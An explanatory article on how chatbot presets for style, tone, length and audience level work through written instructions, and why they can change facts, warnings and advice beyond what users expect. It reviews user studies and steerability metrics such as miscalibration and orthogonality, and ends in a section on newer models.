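# Why chatbot style, length and expertise options do not change answers the way users expect

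## What are style, length and expertise options, and what happens when one is selected?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next. Most questions have many acceptable answers, which can be long or short, formal or chatty, and written for a child or a specialist. Companies that make chatbots and AI writing tools therefore often offer preset options, which let people choose a ready-made way of answering. Some options set the tone, some set the length, and others set the audience level, meaning how expert the intended reader is.

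The label on an option usually names one property, and users tend to expect only that property to change. Someone who picks a shorter answer wants the same answer in fewer words. But the change can be larger or smaller than the user wanted, and facts, advice, warnings and examples can change too. This is partly because, in most chatbots, selecting an option adds written instructions to the text from which the model produces its answer.

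### ChatGPT's two menus

ChatGPT has the fullest set of preset options among the big general-purpose chatbots. In its settings, under Personalization, a dropdown called "Base style and tone" holds what OpenAI calls personalities. OpenAI lists seven: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Most of them date from November 2025, when, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), the company expanded an earlier set that included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. (OpenAI has since retired the Nerdy style, according to a release note reposted by devicebase.)

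OpenAI's descriptions of the personalities cover content as well as tone. Professional uses business jargon for the user's field. Efficient gives the direct answer first and occasionally adds references for factual claims, while Friendly may ask a clarifying question before giving guidance. Candid includes "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs", so a user who picks it for its plain speaking also gets, by design, more discussion of what could go wrong.

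A second menu lets users make finer adjustments. OpenAI added it on December 19, 2025, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Users can set each of four characteristics (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis) to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* states that choosing less warmth or less enthusiasm should "keep the same response length and completeness", but it makes no such commitment for More.

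Neither menu has a setting for length alone, although Efficient comes close, and neither has one for audience level. A ChatGPT user who wants answers for a ten-year-old has to say so, either in the chat or in custom instructions, which are preferences that the user writes once and ChatGPT supplies to the model in later chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the more expensive plans.

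### Other chatbots, writing tools and developer settings

The styles menu in the Claude app originally offered four presets, Normal, Concise, Formal and Explanatory, and later gained a fifth, Learning. Anthropic says in *Styles are moving to skills* that it is removing Concise, Explanatory and Formal, and that the menu will disappear once the migration is complete. Learning remains available as a skill, a saved set of instructions that the user switches on. Styles that users wrote themselves also become skills, which are disabled until the user enables them. Anthropic suggests that everyone else describe the tone and format they want in ordinary written instructions.

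Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, still offers presets. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a Default and four alternatives: Proactive, Concise, Explanatory and Learning. Proactive makes Claude start work without asking routine questions, and Learning makes it leave some of the code for the user to write, so these two have little to do with wording.

Google mostly relies on users to say what they want in their own words. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* tells users to ask in the chat for simpler language or more detail. Users of the Gemini app can also save lasting preferences, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Gemini in Google Workspace, the company's office suite, uses a separate set of written instructions. In September 2026, Google announced that these would also apply in Drive,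 Chat, Slides, Sheets and Gmail (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*). The instructions can include an audience level. For example, a sample instruction in Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* tells Gemini to remember that a class is at high-school level.

Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had a mode called Real Talk that let users choose a standard or compressed depth and a standard or casual writing style, according to Windows Report's *Copilot Real Talk Goes Global as Microsoft Pushes More Human-Like AI*. Microsoft launched it in January 2026 and had dropped it by March. The company called it an experiment, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026). Microsoft has also tested a personality selector like ChatGPT's, but only the default setting worked when TestingCatalog described it in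 *Microsoft tests new personality selector for Copilot*. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, offers custom instructions with suggested wordings.

Sliders were best suited to writing tools. Canvas, an editing panel that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2024, let writers adjust a draft's length and set its reading level between kindergarten and graduate school. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew canvas from its then-current models on May 28, 2026, but kept it available to paying users on older models for a limited time. Adobe still has dedicated controls. Its *Customize AI responses*, from July 2026, describes separate Style, Tone and Format settings in Adobe's AI Assistant, along with a setting for how the assistant reasons.

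Software developers who use models through a programming interface (API) rather than an app have had a setting called verbosity. OpenAI documents it for its GPT-5 models with the values low, medium and high, and says that it influences the level of detail but sets no hard limit. It is less clear whether the newer GPT-6 models have the setting, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* doesn't mention it and recommends written prompts for controlling style and structure. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many firms' models, still offers the setting, and its *Verbosity* lists five levels from low to max.

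### From a menu choice to an answer

Suppose a user selects Friendly and then asks about a sore knee. The app saves the selection. When the user sends the question, the company's software puts together one long text for the model. The text begins with the system prompt, which tells the model how to behave and which the user normally never sees. The system prompt also contains the wording for Friendly. The software adds the user's custom instructions and saved memories, then the conversation so far, and then the question.

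The model processes all of this at once. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks a token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This process produces the medical content and the friendliness together, so a token that makes the answer warmer could instead have been part of a warning about swelling.

An output style in Anthropic's Claude Code is a set of instructions that the software sends with every request, and "nothing enforces it". OpenAI is less explicit than Anthropic about how ChatGPT's options work. It titled a January 2026 change to the default personality "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", which ties personality to the system prompt. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT gets tone controls* that the characteristics likely work as an extension of custom instructions. ChatGPT's menus therefore most probably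 work through written instructions too, but OpenAI hasn't published the wording, and it may also train its models on the options.

Selecting a style can remove instructions. When a Claude Code user switches to a custom style, the full version of the system prompt loses its built-in section on software engineering, which covers things like how to verify work, unless the user sets an extra field in the style's file. Someone who wrote a style only to get a drier tone could end up with less checking of the code. Anthropic documents this, and the built-in styles all keep the section.

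When told to be concise, a model has to work out from context how short the answer should be and what to leave out. The same instruction can therefore shorten different answers by different amounts and change their content, whereas a volume knob changes only loudness, has the same effect with each turn, and leaves the melody unchanged. The closest equivalent to a knob is `max_output_tokens`, a setting in OpenAI's developer interface that strictly limits how many tokens the model can generate. Generation stops at the limit even if the answer is unfinished, so a developer who wants a complete answer in 80 words still has to ask for one in a written instruction.

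Some options fall between a written instruction and a knob because the developer has trained the model to follow them. During training, the developer pairs a fixed signal, such as a number from 1 to 10, with answers that have the matching property, until the signal changes that property fairly reliably. OpenAI's verbosity setting may work this way. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user reported that the setting reaches the model as a line of text giving the desired verbosity on a ten-point scale, with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 5. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the report is right, the step from medium to high is three times the step from low to medium, which users would be unlikely to guess from the names. Training also doesn't guarantee that an option works. The thread began because the low setting seemed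 to have no effect when the model's reasoning was off.

Trained options are also not clearly separate from plain instructions. OpenAI uses information from people's custom instructions to improve its models. Its example is teaching a model to adapt to such instructions "without overdoing it", which suggests that models had been overdoing it.

### Why the same settings give different answers

A chatbot will usually word its answer differently when given the same prompt again under the same settings. These differences are called sampling variation. They arise because the software samples from the probable tokens and doesn't always take the most probable one, and a different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Google's Gemini uses this variation in its Regenerate button, which produces another version of the latest answer, and arrows let the user switch between versions.

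Developers have long been able to reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, but this option is becoming less available. OpenAI tells developers using GPT-6 to remove temperature, and a related setting called `top_p`, whenever the model's reasoning is on. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

A user who asks a question under Default, then switches to Friendly and asks it again, sees the effect of the switch mixed with the variation that would appear between two Default answers. If the second answer lacks a piece of advice, the personality may have caused the omission, or a second Default answer might have lacked it too. OpenAI's help page has the same limitation because it shows only one example answer per personality for each prompt.

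### What an option covers and what overrides it

OpenAI intends a personality to apply to the chatbot's own conversation. If a user asks for an email draft, a code snippet, a social media post or a résumé, the requested text should follow the user's instructions and the context, not necessarily the personality. For example, if a user selects Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, the chatbot should write ordinary functional code. OpenAI also says that a personality does not change the model's capabilities or safety rules.

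The selected personality is only one of several influences on ChatGPT's answers. A saved memory that conflicts with it, such as a preference for serious and professional answers, "may override or reduce" its visible traits. What the user types in the chat can also adjust or obscure the personality. If a user picks Quirky and gets a serious answer, the cause may be something they told ChatGPT months ago.

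OpenAI ranks instructions for conflicts of this kind in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Since September 2025 the order has been root, system, developer, user, guideline, and no one can override root rules. Read literally, that ranking puts anything in the system prompt above a user's request. But OpenAI says that requests in the chat can change how a personality comes across, so the personality text is presumably a default that a user's request can override.

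The Concise style in Claude Code shortens answers by dropping the lead-in, the narration of steps and the closing recap. Anthropic wrote exceptions into the style, so error reports, failing test output, security warnings, confirmations of destructive actions and any explanation the user requests should keep their full content. These exceptions are instructions too, and the model can fail to follow them, but users can learn more from them than from the label alone about what Concise is supposed to leave unchanged.

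### When a change takes effect

OpenAI applies one rule to both personalities and custom instructions, and a narrower rule to characteristics. It has also published a second rule for custom instructions that conflicts with the first.

| Setting | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT personality | In all chats, including existing ones |
| ChatGPT characteristics | In the current chat and new chats |
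| ChatGPT custom instructions | Immediately in all chats, including existing ones; but only in future conversations, according to the FAQ on the same page |
| Claude Code output style | From the next message |

The contradiction over custom instructions may be left over from an older rule. The rule for personalities did change. *Apply personality to all your chats*, an item in the magazine Computeractive, notes that a new personality used to affect only new chats but now affects existing ones too. The rule for characteristics leaves unclear what happens when a user reopens an older chat.

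A new setting doesn't rewrite the answers already in a chat. They remain part of the model's input, so if a user switches to Efficient after twenty long, chatty replies, the instruction to be brief conflicts with twenty examples in the same chat. A new chat applies the setting without those examples.

A setting's effect can also change even if the user leaves the setting alone. More and Less are relative to Default, which OpenAI sometimes changes. OpenAI made Default more conversational in January 2026, and in May it retuned GPT-5.5 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, to give fewer overlong and bullet-heavy answers. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* warns that tone or style may shift when a new model replaces an old one. Since October 7, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT running GPT-6 can also choose automatically between plain text, visuals and interactive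 elements. OpenAI did not explain in that announcement what happens when the user has asked for fewer headers and lists.

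## What do users expect an option to change?

Someone who picks an option from a chatbot's menu usually has only its name, and perhaps a line of description, to go on. From these the user forms a mental model, a working idea of what the option does. It tends to include four expectations:

- The answer will change in the direction that the label names.
- Each step will make a noticeable difference, and the steps will be about equal.
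- Nothing else in the answer will change.
- The option will have the same effect each time.

Few users would spell out what they expect an option to change. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from what people wanted, and what annoyed them, when they tried researchers' experimental controls.

### Where the expectations come from

Users infer the direction of a change from the everyday meaning of a label, so they expect Friendly to produce a warmer answer. But many labels name a category, and users have to turn it into a direction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built an interface that turns phrases in a prompt into sliders, menus and switches. They distinguish choices between separate categories, such as file formats, from degrees along a scale, such as more or less formal. ChatGPT's Professional is an entry in a list,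 but a user could easily take it to mean "more formal than Default".

Users expect even steps largely because sliders work that way elsewhere. On a phone, each movement up the brightness slider makes the screen a little brighter, and moving it back undoes the change. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, used sliders in a writing tool because a writer may want a draft slightly more formal or much more concise. Their software finds how a model's drafts for a given prompt tend to differ, labels each difference automatically and offers it as a slider. They warn that a label may be wrong or that one slider may change several properties together, and neither problem is visible on the slider itself.

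Vendors encourage the belief that nothing else will change. OpenAI says that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates" and describes the characteristics menu as a way to keep the same capabilities and "adjust the vibe". These statements cover only what the model can do and how it talks, but it is easy to read them as a promise that the same question will get the same facts and advice under any setting.

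People's experience with each other also suggests that changing how something is explained won't change its substance. A doctor can explain a diagnosis to a colleague and then to the patient's ten-year-old child. The child hears much less detail, but the recommended treatment is the same. The doctor has settled the content before choosing the words, whereas a chatbot produces both together. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly warns that when scientists use models in place of people in experiments, human-like answers can lead them to expect a model to carry its performance over to related tasks as a person would.

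Users probably expect an option to have a consistent effect because settings in other software do. A font size stays the same once chosen, and OpenAI applies a personality to every chat. Users may accept that wording varies between answers, but they are less likely to expect a warning to appear one day and be missing the next.

Tone is the easiest change to check, and people may judge an option by tone alone. A TechRadar reviewer who spent a weekend with ChatGPT's settings reported in *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* that they do "exactly what they say on the tin". The reviewer's evidence was that ChatGPT could sound like someone from human resources or like an overly dramatic friend. This supports the expectation that an option changes the tone in the direction its name suggests, but it doesn't show whether the advice stayed the same.

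### Norman's two gulfs

Donald Norman, the cognitive scientist who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), described two gaps a person has to cross when using a system. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the system offers. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system has done and what the person can tell about it. On a stove with four burners and a row of four identical knobs, the cook has to work out which knob controls the back left burner. If the burners heat slowly and don't glow, the cook then has to wait to find out whether that was the right knob.

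ChatGPT's Efficient personality involves both gulfs. A user who wants shorter answers faces the gulf of execution, because there is no setting for length alone and the user has to guess that Efficient is the closest match. According to OpenAI, Efficient also sorts a problem into "inputs, levers, and outputs" where it can, which the user never asked for.

The user then has to judge the result, and the difficulty of doing so is called the gulf of evaluation. OpenAI's help page gives sample answers to a request for quick advice before a big presentation. The Default answer is to take a slow breath, make eye contact, smile and pause. The Efficient answer is to choose one core message and repeat it in the opening, body and closing. The second answer is shorter, as the user wanted, but it also contains different advice, about the structure of the talk rather than nerves. A user who sees only the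 Efficient answer can't know that the breathing advice is missing. Even a user who sees both can't be sure that Efficient caused the difference, because answers also vary randomly from one run to the next.

Zhang and colleagues find the same two gulfs in ordinary prompting. Users resort to vague phrases such as "more concise" and "not that concise", and as they make more requests, they lose track of which one caused which change. Preset options help with the gulf of execution, because picking from a list is easier than finding the words. They can also show people choices they would not have thought of. Of the 16 people who tried the sliders that Mallavarapu and Gu built, 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

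A list of options does little to help users see what an option changed (the gulf of evaluation), so both teams added a way to show each control's effect on the text. Mallavarapu and Gu's tool marks the text that a slider has added, deleted or altered, partly so that writers can spot unintended side effects. In Zhang and colleagues' interface, pointing at a control highlights the words it influenced.

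### Three meanings of "simple"

Sometimes the label is ambiguous. A user who asks for a simpler answer could want fewer technical terms, fewer facts or a shorter text. The table shows each of these changes made to one invented sentence about high blood pressure.

| Version | Sentence | Words | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hypertension raises the risk of stroke, myocardial infarction and chronic kidney disease. | 12 | 3 |
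| Fewer technical terms | High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, heart attack and long-term kidney disease. | 14 | 3 |
| Fewer facts | Hypertension raises the risk of stroke. | 6 | 1 |
| Shorter text | Hypertension raises stroke, MI and CKD risk. | 7 | 3 |

Removing the technical terms made the sentence longer. Shortening the original without losing a fact made it harder to read, because most people don't know the abbreviations. The only version that was shorter and no harder to read left out facts, and a patient with kidney trouble would be worse off with it.

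Zhang and colleagues sort the preferences people express in prompts into format, tone, audience, length and content. They count "explain to a 5-year-old" as a preference about audience, "short" as one about length and "no jargon" as one about content. Someone who picks "simple" could mean any or all of these three, and the model has to infer which.

Simplifying can also add text on purpose, as when a writer explains a difficult term in plain words instead of deleting it. Researchers call this elaborative simplification. A student might find the longer, easier-to-follow passage exactly right, while a user who wants a quick, easy answer might consider it a failure.

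### What users wanted from a complexity slider

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked people what they wanted from a control for answer complexity. Each of the 16 participants named two STEM topics that interested them but that they knew little about. They then spent 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 15 minutes with one that had a complexity slider, numbered from 1 (least complex) to 5, under its answers. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them after each session.

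All 16 people wanted less jargon as they moved the slider down, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. So most of them wanted "less complex" to mean all three. The agreement on jargon is the clearest evidence that users share an idea of which way such a control should move. The other two counts complicate the expectation that only one property will change, because most of these people saw losing some information as part of the slider's purpose, not a side effect. The counts don't show which facts they were willing to lose.

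The size of the steps was a problem. Ten participants thought that five levels was about right, but ten also said that the levels needed to be more distinct. Six of them found some neighboring levels hard to tell apart, such as 1 and 2, or 4 and 5. The slider's design may explain part of this. Participants saw the numbers 1 to 5, but the prompt behind them asked the model, GPT-5 mini, to write for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Someone who moved the slider to 1 and expected the plainest possible explanation got one written for a college student. Moving from 4 to 5 changed the reader from a postdoctoral to a senior researcher, and even a human writer might struggle to make that difference visible. (When Panigrahi and August tested models separately, they found that some steps even went in the wrong direction.)

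Participants also wanted consistency. Thirteen found the ordinary chatbot inconsistent, with too much information or jargon in some answers and too little in others. Seven typed the level they wanted into the chat, including four who had not yet seen the slider. Thirteen of the 16 liked the slider's flexibility.

The sample was small and unusual. Twelve of the 16 participants were master's or doctoral students, most worked in computer science, and 11 used language models at least once a day. They are used to reading difficult text and may mind losing detail more than most people. The study is weak evidence of what a parent or a patient would expect from a button marked "simple".

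### Tone sliders at work

*Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a larger study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tested tone sliders with 327 employees of one large technology company. Participants tried chatbots for seven purposes, including coding, customer service and workplace wellbeing. They could set formality, empathy, sociability, humor and personification (how human the chatbot seems) to any of five levels.

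Participants rated how well the replies matched their settings at 3.75 out of 5 on average, between "moderately well" and "very well". Only 14% chose "extremely well". The test was favorable because participants had read a definition and examples for every level, while a ChatGPT user gets much less guidance. The researchers had also already fixed a problem from early trials, where the chatbot kept showing moderate to high empathy when a user expressed sadness, even at the lowest setting. They fixed it by instructing the model to draft a reply, check it against the settings and revise it.

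Users also noticed changes that weren't named on any slider. One participant complained that too much empathy led to "obnoxiously long-winded and low-value answers". Others made similar complaints about formality and sociability. Some of the extra length was unavoidable because the researchers defined very high sociability as including small talk and several follow-up questions. To make an answer much more sociable without changing its length, the model would have to cut something else.

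The definitions also show how hard it is to make every step noticeable. At the lowest level of empathy, the chatbot should not recognize the user's emotion. At the next level, it should recognize the emotion but not acknowledge it or offer support, so a reader would have trouble telling the two replies apart.

People wanted different amounts of each trait for different tasks. On average, they preferred an empathy level of 3.41 for wellbeing and 2.14 for coding, a difference of more than one step on the slider. Users may therefore want an option to behave predictably but prefer different settings in different chats. The study measured preferences using chatbots that could not solve real problems, so it can't show whether moving a slider changed the facts or advice in a useful answer.

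### How a few answers become a general belief

Nobody can try an option on every kind of question, so users generalize from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize about a model's correctness. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

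For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. A separate model that the researchers trained on these judgments predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also generalized in ways that would make sense for a human but failed for a machine. In one case, they saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. The largest models tested could give people false confidence, which mattered most where mistakes had serious consequences.

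Those models are now old, and their particular mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. The human habit still matters for preset options, although Vafa and colleagues didn't study style. A user might try Friendly on a question about rainy days, notice only a warmer tone, and assume that only the tone will change for a question about medication too. In one experiment from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants see a model's answer to one question and guess its answer to a follow-up, setting aside their own views on what is correct. A similar experiment could test users' expectations of preset options by showing people a Default answer and asking which facts and warnings would still be there under Friendly.

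People also have trouble predicting the effect of instructions they wrote themselves. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had participants design emotional-support chatbots and compared their expectations with measurements of the model's internal activity. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 analyzable traits. The result is only suggestive because the model was small and the study did not compare expectations with ratings of its replies.

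In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining how an AI writing assistant works helps people use it better. Their 48 participants knew little about such assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, and the rest watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generates suggestions. Everyone then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, which offered five suggestions at a time. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

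The longer video improved people's understanding, but the two groups used the assistant in much the same way. Rismani and colleagues found no significant difference in how often participants requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or gave the assistant instructions. Participants' needs at that moment and whether a suggestion sounded right mattered more, with mental models "playing a more limited role". The better-informed group left more errors in their letters. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

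The study used one short task with planted errors, and catching a misspelling is different from noticing that advice has been left out. The groups also differed in their share of native English speakers (67% in the group with the short video and 42% in the other), although the researchers found no sign that this explained the extra errors. Still, the result is evidence against relying on explanation alone. Rismani and colleagues recommend that designers put more effort into features that show users the quality of a suggestion or offer alternatives. For a preset option, that would mean showing the user what changed.

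## How is the gap between the requested and the actual change measured?

An answer can miss a request through miscalibration, where the requested property changes too much or too little, or through side effects, where other properties change too. An overall rating, like the one office workers gave the tone sliders, does not separate the two. Someone who gives a low rating might have wanted a bigger change in formality, or might have disliked the extra length that came with it.

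Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, worked out how to measure the two separately. They studied steerability, which is how closely a model's output matches the combination of attributes a user asked for. They focused on rewriting, where a person gives a model a text and asks for a version that is, say, harder to read and slightly longer. They published the final version of the paper in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

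### Texts as points

An attribute is any property of a text that someone can measure. Chang and colleagues picked four and scored each with a fixed formula, so that they could check the scoring and wouldn't confuse a scoring mistake with a model's mistake:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates a US school grade from the number of words per sentence and syllables per word.
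- Formality is the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Vocabulary diversity reflects how far a text runs, on average, before repeated words make up too much of it.
- Length is the number of words.

Each score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, based on the range found in 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, book passages and TV show recaps. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9, so a step of 0.1 is about one school grade. For length, a step of 0.1 is about 143 words.

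The scores are coordinates that place each text at a point, and a request is a move from a starting point to a target. For two attributes, a graph can show reading difficulty from left to right and formality from bottom to top. A request for a harder text is a move to the right, and any movement up or down is a side effect.

### Steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality

Call the starting point s, the target t and the result r. The gap between target and result, t − r, has two parts. One part, p, lies along the line of the requested move, and the other, q, is at right angles to it. Vertical bars stand for length:

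- Steering error = |t − r|
- Miscalibration = |p| ÷ |t − s|
- Orthogonality = |q| ÷ |r − s|

Miscalibration is the error relative to the size of the move the user requested, while orthogonality is the sideways movement relative to the size of the move the model actually made. All three measures are 0 for a perfect result.

Suppose a user has a text that reads at about a seventh-grade level and scores (0.4, 0.4), where the first number is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The user wants it at a tenth-grade level but no more formal, so the target is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.6), which is about ninth grade and clearly more formal.

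| Measure | Calculation | Value | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering error | √(0.1² + 0.2²) | 0.224 | How far the text is from the one they wanted, counting both attributes |
| Miscalibration | 0.1 ÷ 0.3 | 0.33 | The change in difficulty was off by a third of what they asked for |
| Orthogonality | 0.2 ÷ √(0.2² + 0.2²) | 0.71 | A large part of what the model did was to make the text more formal, which they didn't ask for |

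Miscalibration doesn't show whether a text changed too little or too much. Here the text only reached 0.6, but a text that overshot to 0.8 would also score 0.33.

Orthogonality measures how much of the movement went in unrequested directions. It is the sine of the angle between the requested move and the actual one, so it is 0 when the model moves straight toward the target and 1 when it moves at a right angle to the request. In the example, the model moved the text as far in formality as in difficulty. That is 45 degrees from the requested direction, so the score is 0.71, not the 0.5 that a simple proportion would give.

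A low orthogonality score can also mislead on its own. A model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1 because none of the requested change happened.

### The rewriting experiment

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts and gave each one 32 different goals, making 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three of the four attributes, chosen at random, and leave the fourth alone. A typical request was to make a text longer, less diverse in its language and more formal. The word "slightly" marked small changes and "much" marked large ones. Before computing the results, the researchers sorted the changes into bands that matched this wording, so a model didn't lose points for failing to guess an exact number. The prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward.

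The mix of goals was deliberately different from what people typically ask for. Requests to make a text longer and more formal are common, and requests to make it shorter and more formal are rare, but the experiment weighted them equally. This is a good way to test whether a model can control attributes separately, but it may make models look worse than they would on everyday requests.

The models included several from OpenAI, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and versions of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In the main tests, the software took the most probable token at each step, which removes nearly all sampling variation, so chance can't explain the side effects.

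Llama-3.3-70B, the largest Llama model tested, had a median steering error of 0.452. Random targets would have given 0.770, so the model was following the instructions, but not closely. If the whole error were in reading difficulty, 0.452 would correspond to between four and five school grades. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429.

Larger models were better calibrated. In the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 0.455 for the one with 70 billion. Orthogonality hardly improved with size. Llama-3.3-70B had the best median, 0.718, which means its answers typically changed in a direction about 46 degrees from the one requested. The other model families showed a similar pattern. Chang and colleagues also tried more detailed prompts, choosing the best of many attempts, and further training, but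 none of these eliminated the side effects.

The orthogonality of 0.718 may partly reflect requested changes made in the wrong proportions, as well as changes that nobody asked for. Each request named three attributes, and orthogonality rises in both cases. Suppose a user wants a text to become harder and more formal by equal amounts, and the model makes it exactly as hard as requested but doesn't change its formality. The orthogonality is 0.71, although the model changed nothing that the user wanted to keep.

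A preset option usually names one property, so a smaller test in the same paper is more relevant. Chang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,024 requests to change either reading difficulty or formality alone, and measured only those two attributes. Mean orthogonality was only 0.147, but mean miscalibration was 0.986, almost as bad as returning every text unchanged. The model returned an exact copy in 13.2% of cases. When asked to change one attribute, this small model mainly changed it too little. The instruction to change nothing else may have contributed, since dropping it improved calibration in the main experiment.

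### Harder texts also became more formal

Researchers call attributes entangled when a model tends to change them together even though they could be changed separately. For example, Chang and colleagues found that when a request to Llama-3.3-70B called for a harder text and didn't mention formality, the text tended to become more formal too.

Formality and reading difficulty often go together in ordinary writing. Legal contracts are both formal and hard to read, and text messages are usually neither. But "The committee rejected the appeal" is formal and easy to read, and a long, rambling message to a friend can be informal and hard to follow.

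The pairing of difficulty and formality makes some requests harder to follow than others. Llama-3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 when a prompt asked for the two to move in the same direction, such as both up, and 0.535 when it asked for them to move in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen3 models tested also did worse when asked for opposite directions.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to make a casual Reddit post more formal but easier to read. Where the writer had mentioned knowing someone from high school, the model wrote "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". The rewrite averaged 1.7 syllables per word, up from 1.1, which adds about seven school grades under the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The model could have offset this with shorter sentences, but it kept them about as long as before.

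Anyone who wants formal but plain answers may have the same problem. A bank explaining a fee to customers, for example, wants a serious tone and easy words. If chatbots also pair formality with harder words, a formal preset would tend to make the explanation harder to read.

Attributes could change together because of the source texts, the model or both. Chang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B by isolating the changes that neither the source text nor the instruction could explain. Several attributes rose and fell together in the source texts, but many of these relationships were reversed in the unexplained changes. So the model wasn't just reproducing patterns from the source texts. This was a small check on one model, and it doesn't explain where the model's own tendencies come from.

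### Do the results apply to chatbot answers?

The experiment's numbers measure change from an original text, which an answer written under a chatbot's Friendly setting doesn't have. The closest substitute is a typical answer under Default. Because answers to the same prompt vary, a tester would need several under each setting to find a typical starting point and a typical result.

A bigger problem is setting the target, because the Friendly option specifies the direction of change but not the amount. Orthogonality depends only on the direction of the request, so a tester could estimate it for Friendly after choosing which attributes to measure. Miscalibration can't be calculated until someone decides how much friendlier the answer should be. Users will disagree about that, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure.

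A model may not treat even a numerical instruction as a user would. Zhang and colleagues, who built the interface that turns phrases into sliders, found that writing a value for the strength of a preference into the prompt gave weaker and less well-calibrated control than directly adjusting the probabilities of the model's next words.

None of the four formulas measures content, which is a more serious limitation. A model could delete a warning about a drug interaction, add a sentence of the same length about something else, and get a perfect score. The formulas can also misjudge what they are supposed to measure. A model that Chang and colleagues had trained to reduce steering error turned a news story into breathless gossip, full of "like" and "totally". The reading level rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6 because the sentences grew from 23 words to 33, even though the words themselves were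 shorter. Few readers would find the new version hard in the way a twelfth-grade textbook is.

As a check, the researchers had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, compare the original texts with the rewrites. Its judgments matched the formulas about 84% of the time on length, 73% on both reading difficulty and formality, and 67% on vocabulary diversity. Guessing would give about 50%. Because the model is small, some of the disagreements were probably its own mistakes.

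Other research suggests that side effects do extend to the content. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people had written in 2021. Even when told to fix only the grammar, the models changed the essays' meaning significantly. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that models asked to improve one passage of a scientific abstract often changed other sentences too, and made larger edits than human writers did. Both results come from editing, where the model is given the original text. A chatbot writing a new answer also has to choose the facts and advice, so a style instruction has more room to affect them.

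### Evidence from newer models

The models that Chang and colleagues tested are no longer current. Several studies from 2026 used newer models, but most of these were small, and none of the studies repeated the original experiment.

The best evidence that miscalibration persists comes from Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*. They had GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash write new passages on four topics, such as public transportation and ancient trade routes. Each passage had a target length and one of five difficulty levels, each defined as a range of school grades. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash matched the requested grade range 31.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast matched it 21.1% of the time.

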